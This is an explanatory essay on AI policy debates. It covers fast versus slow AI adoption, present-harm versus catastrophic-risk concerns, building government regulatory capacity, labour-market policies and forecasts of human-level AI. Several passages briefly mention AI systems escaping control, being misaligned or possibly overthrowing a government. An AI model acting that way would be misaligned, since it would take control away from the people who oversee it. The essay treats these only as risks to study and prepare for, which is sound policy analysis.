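In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the writer Scott Alexander disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly. One reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is that AI might redesign the factory itself, which a dynamo could not do.

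OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. Human-level AI could by definition do those engineers' job, and thousands of customers could use it at once. It could also rewrite a company's old software, put its records in order and train its staff. If so, the slow spread of today's systems is weak evidence of how fast human-level AI would spread.

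The philosopher Seth Lazar gives another reason to expect fast adoption. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025), he points out that most of the economy already runs on software from companies that build or finance advanced AI. These companies can add a new model to that software with an overnight update. Start-ups have also built products that will become useful only when models improve, and some industries could then change very quickly.

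Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an overnight update is only deployment. In the September guide, they mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Better engineering advice would not have fixed this, because many of the obstacles are decisions that other people have to make. AI could draft a new licensing law in a minute, but the legislature would still have to pass it.

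The speed of adoption probably differs from one industry to another. A new advertising agency that ran almost entirely on AI would have no old habits to change, and it could take customers from established agencies that had them. A court or an air traffic authority has no such competitor. Slow adoption is therefore a better prediction for public services and heavily regulated industries than for the whole economy. A government that judged AI's progress by how its own offices used it could badly underestimate that progress.

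### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. According to *Lab vs. Life*, the main disagreement is about where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience of using the previous one in the real world.

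In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Strong AGI, as they defined it, can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

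They also agreed on much of policy. They wrote that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. AI should not control nuclear weapons or make important government decisions on its own. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems, and governments need enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. Both sides thought it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

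Some of their joint expectations already look doubtful. They thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on that test in 2026, though only with special software around it. They also wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), which found "mounting evidence" that AI agents could do this on certain kinds of tasks.

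The article was sceptical about the operating system itself. Google had said the agents built it from a single prompt, but that prompt was thousands of lines long. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents might have copied one. Google released neither the code nor the records that would show whether they had. The article still accepted that agents could now make progress for very long periods without getting stuck.

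The two sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof that VentureBeat reported came more than two years before that date. It does not contradict the prediction, because people still guided the work, but that depends mostly on the word "independently".

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that their main prediction concerns effects on society, and that a laboratory breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about it. The economy still fit their view in May 2026, when Thompson's essay described average growth in the United States and unemployment below 5%. But a government cannot use this evidence to decide which side is right, because *AI 2027* also forecasts a fairly ordinary economy until strong AGI is close.

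AI's role in AI research is a more useful sign. In a footnote to the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, and so far it has. *AI 2027* also predicted a gradual increase, but followed by a sharp acceleration, so the disagreement is now about whether outside constraints will slow that research down as AI takes over more of it.

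### The argument from present harms

The other case against a special priority, based on present harms, would stand even if AI spread very quickly. A reviewer in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes or misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor think bias, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. But they also want governments to help AI spread, while campaigners on present harms often ask first whether anyone should use a particular system at all.

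AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, set out this position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the way AGI has come to dominate the debate.

Part of their complaint is that people treat AGI as inevitable, when governments could encourage or prevent it. If ministers assume that AGI is coming, they ask how to align it instead of asking what kinds of AI people want, who should build them and under what limits, or whether a town has enough water for another data centre.

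Loi and colleagues also distrust the arithmetic behind some arguments about extinction. Multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any benefit to people alive now, such as a hospital, but the 1% is only somebody's opinion. The method also gives more weight to dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate with other countries against a catastrophe, but this risk gets much less attention. And someone who thinks that certain rights are absolute will not accept that a large enough number can outweigh them.

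Finally, they argue that this way of thinking is convenient for AI companies. A company keeps making profits unless AI destroys humanity, in which case nobody will care about profits. It can therefore look responsible by funding research on extinction, while avoiding questions about discrimination or working conditions that might cost it money this year.

The criticism of arithmetic is strong against people who rest their case on trillions of future lives. It weakens the case for preparing now much less, because an AI takeover in the 2030s would harm people who are already alive. A health ministry does not count unborn generations when it buys vaccines for a possible pandemic. The argument about companies is also incomplete. If warnings of catastrophe served companies so well, companies should have welcomed laws based on them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some instead fought California's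 AI safety bill in 2024, though companies may like the warnings and still oppose regulation.

### Technological determinism

Critics use "technological determinism" for two mistakes. Loi and colleagues use it for the belief that AGI is inevitable, and Lazar uses it for the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties, without studying the society that will use it. Lazar thinks much of the theory of existential risk from AI contains this second mistake, because some theorists conclude that superintelligence will kill everyone whatever the world is like when it arrives. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who imagine AGI as a substance that will dissolve human institutions.

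Lazar finds the same mistake among people who worry about present technology. Some predicted that search engines and social media would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers, or that AI-written text would destroy democracy by itself. "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a fairer test of how far foresight can go. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded.

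Lazar sees this as a reason to study the future more carefully. He would ask what hazards a plausible extension of today's AI would create in today's institutions, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For instance, capable AI agents would enter an economy where a few large platforms already hold great power, so they would probably increase that power unless somebody intervened. He thinks even transformative AI is close enough to study this way, because it has a real chance of arriving within a decade and will probably resemble current systems.

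Lazar also points to early research showing that machine learning could discriminate against minorities when employers or courts used it to make decisions. He believes this warning has kept the actual damage smaller than one might have feared. Work on bias is now the standard example of attention to present harms, but it began partly as a forecast, so the line between present and future harms looks less firm.

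### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Loi and colleagues support their claim about diverted resources mainly with grants and job advertisements. The foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to research on AI safety, and OpenAI offered grants for work on superhuman systems. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised fewer research jobs on social effects than on speculative dangers. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

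These facts show that people worried about advanced AI have money and access, but not that anyone else lost money or access as a result. A donor who gave up on AI safety might spend the money on malaria nets rather than on studies of biased software. To show such a loss, one would need to find a budget that shrank, or a regulator that dropped a case, because of the interest in AGI.

Lazar calls the complaint about limited attention "wrong on every level" and says only evidence can settle whether campaigning on one issue hurts another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provided some evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about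 catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Legislators do not seem to have lost interest either. American state legislatures considered about 700 bills on AI in 2024, when arguments about extinction were already prominent, and passed dozens of them. Nobody can say how many they would have passed without those arguments. Still, the evidence so far gives little support to the idea that public concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other.

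Several researchers had tried to end the quarrel before it became so heated. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two groups had good reasons to work together, because what people do about today's systems affects how well they can handle later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels caused confusion because people use them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects are felt or how long they last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Mass surveillance, for example, needs only existing technology but could keep a dictatorship in power for generations, so it does not fit neatly under either label.

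Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed a more practical solution borrowed from legal theory, in which people agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. One official might want companies to report serious AI incidents to catch discrimination, and another might want early signs of a system escaping control, but both can vote for the same law. The joint statement in Asterisk is a good example of such an agreement. Loi and colleagues are more pessimistic and think real dialogue is impossible as long as one side's calculations always put extinction first.

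Agreement of this kind also has limits. No shared policy can both keep powerful models in a few hands and release them to everyone. Even if public concern can grow without limit, a regulator's staff time is limited, so the two kinds of work will still compete for it unless the regulator employs more people who understand machine learning.

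## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

A government can hire people who understand machine learning before it decides what rules they will enforce. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI base a strategy on this idea. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the staff, information and legal authority to regulate it well if they ever have to. The strategy resembles a financial option, where a buyer pays a little today for the right, but not the duty, to buy something later.

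The argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

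In a web preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list of assumptions omits this. The argument is stronger without it, because people who expect AI to do more harm than good have just as much reason to want competent regulators.

Winter and Bullock do not try to show that transformative AI could come within ten years. Bullock (2026) later extended the period to about 15 years and thought that even a small chance would be enough to justify preparing. Some of the measures do not depend on a date. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, also want companies to report serious incidents and governments to protect whistleblowers.

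### Against waiting and against precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this, because they think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments will intervene whatever libertarians want, and an unprepared government is more likely to do it badly.

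Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts an extreme version of this, in which the American government bans private work on transformative AI and starts an "AGI Manhattan Project", perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock compare such a government to a student working through the night before an exam. Officials who already had good information might run the project better or find a less drastic alternative, so people who fear heavy-handed regulation have a reason to want well-informed regulators.

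Winter and Bullock also reject the maximal reading of the precautionary principle, though they object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue their research if democracies stopped. Since nobody can calculate the balance, they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can draw that lesson only from technologies they survived, which makes it poor evidence about one that might kill everyone.

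They object to "anticipatory governance" too, by which they mean predicting a technology's course and writing rules before anyone needs them. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of the law obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better, although the harms of social media are a reason to doubt that. Radical optionality is itself a form of anticipatory governance in the broader sense that Guston and Fuerth use.

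### What governments would build

Governments first need information, and a law can make companies publish facts about their models or report them privately to an agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's claims, while private reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require publication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for much more detail, some of which goes only to regulators. Winter and Bullock would later add auditors to check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

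Employees may know about dangers that no report mentions. California protects workers who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. SB 53 protects people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks, so a marketing employee who found the same evidence would not qualify. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger.

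Winter and Bullock want regulators rather than legislators to define which models a law covers, because regulators can update a definition faster. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed to pass a new bill to cover such models. The drawback of leaving the definition to regulators is that unelected officials would decide whom the law binds.

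Governments would also test models themselves and pay for independent testing. They would help companies protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If a foreign state steals the weights of a dangerous model, delaying the model's release no longer prevents that state from using it. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, with compliance required for some government grants and contracts.

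All this requires experts, and companies can pay them far more than governments do. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the American government could call on in an emergency.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify spending that much. Loi and colleagues' criticism of multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes also applies here. The number of experts would also remain limited however much governments spent, so a measure with a 95% chance of failure might occupy people who could have done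 something more useful.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can help show when building capacity is the best choice. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years. Each policy leads to a loss for society, measured on a scale where 100 is the loss if transformative AI arrives and the government has waited.

| Policy | Loss if it does not arrive | Loss if it arrives | Expected loss |
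|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Write rules now | 20 | 40 | 20 + 20p |
| Build capacity | 2 | 50 | 2 + 48p |
| Build capacity, but too late to use it | 2 | 90 | 2 + 88p |

Early rules cause a loss of 20 even if transformative AI never comes, because they delay useful products. If it does come, they reduce the loss only to 40, because officials had to guess at the risks when writing them. Building capacity first costs the government and companies very little, but it leaves a loss of 50 if transformative AI comes, because officials start writing rules later.

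Building capacity is better than both waiting and writing rules when p is between about 4% and 64%, because 2 + 48p is then less than both 100p and 20 + 20p. People who disagree widely about when transformative AI will come could therefore still agree to build capacity.

If the government cannot use its capacity in time, the loss is 90 instead of 50. Building capacity is then better than waiting only if p is above about 17%, and worse than writing rules if p is above about 26%. Two officials who both put p at 40% should therefore disagree about policy if one expects the new agency to be ready and the other does not. At p = 50%, a government should prefer capacity to rules only if it is more than 80% sure that the agency will be ready.

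Winter and Bullock assume that institutions take years to build. That is a reason to start early, but it is a problem for their case if transformative AI is only two years away, because a new agency might not be ready by then.

Even a well-staffed agency might be unable to control AI if it acts too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as powerful hardware spreads, algorithms improve or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. The point of no return might pass without anyone recognising it. Barnett therefore recommends acting conservatively now to keep future restrictions possible, and considers the downside relatively small.

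### How much it would burden companies

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place a negligible burden on companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send the agency one email every few months, with information such as safety test results and how they protected their models. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

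Counting emails understates the work, because somebody also has to run the tests and write up the results. But the largest developers already publish safety policies and test their own models, so they would have little extra work to do.

The claim is less convincing for other measures. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are a heavier burden than reports, though some leading companies have asked for audits. Definitions that regulators can change leave a growing company unsure whether next year's rules will apply to it. Legislators probably put the $100 million threshold into SB 1047 to reassure start-ups about this uncertainty.

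Security is the hardest case. Companies can ignore voluntary standards without penalty, yet Aschenbrenner thinks security at the leading companies is so poor that they have little chance of keeping their secrets from a determined effort by China. A company that took this seriously would have to limit which researchers could see which code, which would slow its work. Standards strict enough to keep out foreign intelligence services would therefore probably place a real burden on companies.

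In the worked example, if the burden of building capacity were 10 rather than 2 when transformative AI did not arrive, capacity would be the best policy only when p was between about 17% and 50%, even if the government was ready in time. Building capacity can be the best choice without the burden being negligible, but a heavier burden makes the choice depend much more on the forecast.

### Whether governments would misuse the powers

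Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators who are given new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures produce information rather than power over companies. For example, an official skilled at testing models cannot use that skill to imprison an opponent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, accepting that governments could abuse regulatory capacity but treating that capacity as probably fundamental to any system that can keep up with AI.

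Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers. They point to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies in order to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened steps that a president might need to take quickly in a real emergency, such as cutting a company out of military supply chains and forcing it to modify a model.

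This dispute also exposes a weakness in their safeguards, which rely partly on the White House to supervise agencies. That is no help if the White House is abusing the power. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noted a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission has been the main American regulator of privacy and technology, and the reader thought the ruling would make it hard to build an expert staff there. Winter and Bullock also suggest a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would restrain a president as well as an agency.

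The risk of abuse could easily determine whether building capacity is the best policy. If that risk added an expected loss of 10 to capacity in the worked example, whether or not transformative AI arrived, capacity would be best only when the probability of transformative AI was between about 23% and 29%. This calculation is somewhat unfair to capacity, because officials could also abuse rules written now.

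Leaving out emergency powers reduces the risk of abuse but makes delay more likely. An agency that can test a model but not stop its release has to ask the legislature for help, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Legislators could ease this problem with conditional rules, agreeing in advance that a particular power takes effect only if independent tests find a particular danger, and that it expires unless they renew it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) adds that a state needs to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a threshold is crossed. Otherwise an agency might receive the test results and have no plan for using them.

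### Job policies worth having in any case

The same approach can be used for jobs, where economists disagree about whether AI will raise unemployment briefly or permanently remove most paid work. A least-regret policy is one worth having under every plausible forecast. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined what several economic scenarios would mean for US government debt and concluded that policies that work across scenarios would be especially valuable.

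*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, divides the many proposals into "brakes", "steers", "buffers" and "shifts". The least-regret test in the last column below is not part of the Brookings framework.

| Strategy | Aim | Example | If AI destroys few jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of work to buy time | A tax on robots | Companies have lost productivity for little benefit |
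| Steers | Guide workers and employers towards less vulnerable choices | Training more nurses and electricians | The country still gets workers it was short of |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm from losing a job | Better unemployment insurance | Few extra people claim |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth | A shorter working week; a public wealth fund | A large reform needs some other justification |

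Steers and buffers pass this test most easily. Brakes depend more on one forecast being right, although the extra time they provide may be valuable if jobs disappear quickly.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and control over their lives, their durability across scenarios, and their feasibility. A DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 measures against forecasts that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour, and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. Its assessment used an automated multi-agent method, so the results are structured judgements rather than evidence from people who received negative income tax payments.

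Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income is below a set level, and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and payments stop at earnings of $24,000. The more jobs AI destroys, the more the government pays out, without needing a new law. Payments cost $12 billion a year for every million people left with no earnings.

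A universal basic income pays everyone, whatever they earn. Paying $12,000 to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, although higher taxes could recover much of that from people with good incomes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls basic income expensive and warns that it might reduce productivity and the amount people work, but says some form may become necessary if AI automates nearly all labour. A negative income tax would also be expensive in that case, because the government would have to pay far more people while collecting much less tax on wages.

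### Insurance against a lower wage

Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 can find only a $40,000 job, insurance that covers half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented the idea as one that both American parties might support. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* has since costed a plan to protect workers from AI's disruption of the labour market. Whether such insurance is affordable depends on how many people claim. At $10,000 each, a million claims would cost $10 billion a year and ten million would cost $100 billion.

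*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a less obvious reason to favour wage insurance over basic income. In its economic model, a company that automates a task keeps the whole saving, s. Its former workers then spend less, but the resulting loss, ℓ, is spread across all N companies in the market, so the company bears only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, where α is the share of tasks it has automated and k measures how quickly further automation becomes more expensive.

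Suppose there are ten companies, and automating a task saves one of them $5,000 but costs the ten together $20,000 in lost profits. Ignoring the cost of the change itself, the company gains $3,000, because its own share of the loss is only $2,000, while the group loses $15,000. A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount, so it changes neither the $5,000 nor the $20,000, and companies automate just as much as before. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost income. If that reduces the total loss to $4,000, the same decision leaves the group $1,000 better off. Wage insurance makes the layoff less harmful to everyone else, though it does not make the company any less likely to automate. The model does not cover other possible benefits of a basic income.

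Wage insurance only helps workers who find another job. *Resilient by Design* therefore proposes a safety net with two tiers. People whom AI displaces would first get retraining, wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the aim would change from insuring workers to guaranteeing an income.

### Automatic triggers

A government could write such a change into law in advance, so that help expands when a statistic passes a set level. American unemployment benefits already work partly this way, since they can last longer in states with high unemployment. Help would reach people sooner than if legislators had to design it during a downturn. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses linked to automation occur in the first year of a recession. A legislature that waited to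 see those losses before drafting a programme might not finish until most of them had happened.

A trigger that counted only jobs lost to AI would be hard to run, because economists struggle to separate AI from everything else that affects employment. Companies can also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Brookings calls this "AI washing" and describes how commentators disagreed over whether recent technology layoffs were an example. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids this dispute, and workers who lose their jobs have the same needs whatever the cause.

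Total unemployment could still miss part of the problem. In 2026 surveys reported by Brookings, 55% of business leaders and 68% of investors expected less entry-level hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job has not been laid off and may not qualify for unemployment insurance. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that freelancers often do not qualify either. A government could add the employment rate of young adults to the trigger for longer benefits, but this would not help people who don't qualify unless it widened eligibility first. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

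A low threshold will sometimes release money during an ordinary downturn, while a high one may leave people without help for months. For unemployment benefits, the first mistake is usually less harmful, since the payments go to people who need them and can stop when the statistic improves. A trigger that imposed a large automation tax would be riskier, because companies might cancel investments and not restart them when the tax ended.

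Triggers also work best for programmes that already exist, because a law can automatically double the length of a benefit but cannot introduce a tax that nobody has designed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance where displaced workers need temporary support. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the company expects that governments would need new sources of tax revenue and perhaps a basic income or public investment funds, but it is less certain what would work.

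## How soon human-level AI is expected, and how good such forecasts are

In 2026, well-informed people gave dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to about 2050. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. They also disagree about how far AI can speed up AI research, and much of the best evidence on that is confidential.

### What surveys of researchers found

Survey teams have asked AI researchers much the same question since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people attending three AI conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a survey from late 2019, and Grace and colleagues ran two more in 2022 and 2023. The table gives the year by which each group, taken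 together, saw a 50% chance of the milestone.

| Survey | Machines can do every task, or nearly every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2018 | 2043 for 90% of paid tasks; 2068 for 99% | – |
| 2019 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the year between the last two surveys, and over that year the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. A government planning for emergencies might care more about that 10% chance than about the 2047 date.

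The large gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in 2016, so it was not peculiar to one questionnaire. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer much more than seven years of progress in AI did. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and came up with one based on what the question brought to mind. Both figures come from the same survey, but a minister who saw only 2047 might start preparing, while one who saw only 2116 would leave the problem to later generations.

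Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a later survey of more than 1,000 researchers, taken in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI solved one of those problems with AI in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported followed in November. Forecasts for human-level AI itself cannot be checked yet, but the researchers' median was off by almost thirty years on a question close to their own work.

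Some experts still give a late date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2050 for AGI in spring 2026. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. By contrast, the *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction was right. LEAP's members answered before the autumn's mathematical results and an assessment of Anthropic that changed several other forecasters' minds.

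### How much AI is speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, study its research. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. In their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judge that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

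According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later growth look faster.

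METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that extra computing power for training does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers. Faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work, such as managing a hospital ward.

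Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace of AI progress implies that researchers are getting far more than twice as much done. AI improves through greater computing power and better software. If each used to supply half the progress and only software has sped up, software must advance three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times (3²) the labour.

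Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates a speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If the acceleration kept compounding, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, would give superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

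### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates within days of the assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project did so on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel then brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the views of Christiano, an alignment researcher, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In October, Kanchwala reported the forecast date of DeepMind co-founder Hassabis, and in November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported that of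 his co-founder Legg.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can | Over 50% chance before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, if it could not have both | Probably in 2027 |
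| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One-in-three chance within a year |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
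| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of the earliest forecasts are for automating AI research alone. A system might replace Anthropic's researchers and still be unable to run a school. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models cannot automate all white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn. According to The Decoder, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so even if minimal AGI arrived in 2027, full AGI would follow between about 2030 and 2033.

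The AI Futures Project and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a successful international pause would not prove their forecasts wrong.

Lifland and colleagues estimated their date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their detailed model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They concluded that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, but a sceptic could equally conclude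 that their model is unreliable.

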